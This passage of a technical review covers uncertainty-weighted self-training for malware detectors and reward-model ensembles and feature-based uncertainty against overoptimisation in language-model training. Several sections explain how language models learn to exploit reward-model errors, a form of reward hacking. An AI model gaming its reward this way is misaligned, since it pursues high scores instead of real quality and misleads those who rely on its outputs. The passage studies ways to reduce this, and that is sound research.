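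The table shows F1 scores, which penalize both missed malware and false alarms (100 is perfect). Except in the column for earlier methods, each row uses the model type with which ADAPT did best.

| Files | Never updated | Best earlier self-training method | ADAPT | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2019–2021 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android, 2012–2018 | 57.0 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 89.0 |
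| Windows, 2019–2020 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows, 2018 | 92.3 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF, 2012 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 98.8 |

Self-training helped most on the Android files, where drift was strongest, but it recovered only part of the benefit of true labels. On the PDF files, two older self-training methods scored 29.7 and 60.8, far below models that never updated. ADAPT's gains show that careful selection can prevent such failures, but ADAPT uses neither MI nor variance, so its gains are not evidence for either.

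The point at which weights are computed may matter as much as the score they are based on. *RESTRAIN* (2025) trains a language model on its own votes about the right answer, with a weight for each prompt. When all the weights were 1, accuracy rose at first but dropped sharply after 1,500 steps. Accuracy kept improving when the weights were computed in advance, but collapsed after about 100 steps when they were updated during training. A likely reason is that training on its own votes makes a model more consistent, so weights that increase with consistency rise even when the answers are wrong, unless they are fixed in advance.

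### Reward models that disagree

Language models often learn from human preferences through a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The language model then trains to produce answers with high predicted rewards. Beyond some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. As with the jump at C, training favours the inputs on which the prediction is too high.

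Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance

The last is a penalty rule that uses variance as the uncertainty. Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 2, while another answer gets 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. Ranking by the mean selects the second answer, 2.4 to 2. Ranking by the lowest score selects the first, and so does the penalty rule, because with λ = 0.5 the second answer's score falls to −1.52 while the first's stays at 2.

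Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the training data and to measure the quality of the final answers. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people.

They first used the scores to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. All three rules helped with clean labels, so much of the benefit came from having several models rather than from penalising disagreement. With noisy labels, quality eventually fell with the mean rule but not with the other two.

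When the language model was trained on the scores, the lowest-score and penalty rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented overoptimisation with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced quality.

As with stochastic passes, the variance can't reveal an error that all five models share, so every rule would still reward it. Shared errors are plausible here because the models started from the same pretrained network and used the same preference data. They differed only in the random initialization of their final layer and the order of the examples.

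In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by also varying the pretraining seed across the reward models in an ensemble. These ensembles worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single reward models. But language models still learned to exploit some errors, because all the reward models made similar errors.

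One alternative doesn't depend on disagreement. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a single reward model and measure how unusual an answer's internal features are. If e is the feature vector from the last layer, the uncertainty is proportional to

√(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M is the sum of eeᵀ over the training answers plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose there are two features, and 100 training answers all have the features (1, 0). If the added multiple is 1, M has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. A new answer with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, although there is no second model to disagree.

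The formula's link to the true error assumes an infinitely wide network. Still, Zhang, Ton and colleagues report less overoptimisation and better answers on dialogue and summarisation tasks, in an evaluation that included human judges. Their method also does not require keeping several large reward models in memory.

Neither score helps when the preference data are consistently wrong about familiar kinds of answers. If people often chose the longer of two answers even when it was no better, every reward model would learn to favour length. Long answers would also be common in the training data, so both the variance and the feature-based uncertainty would stay low.
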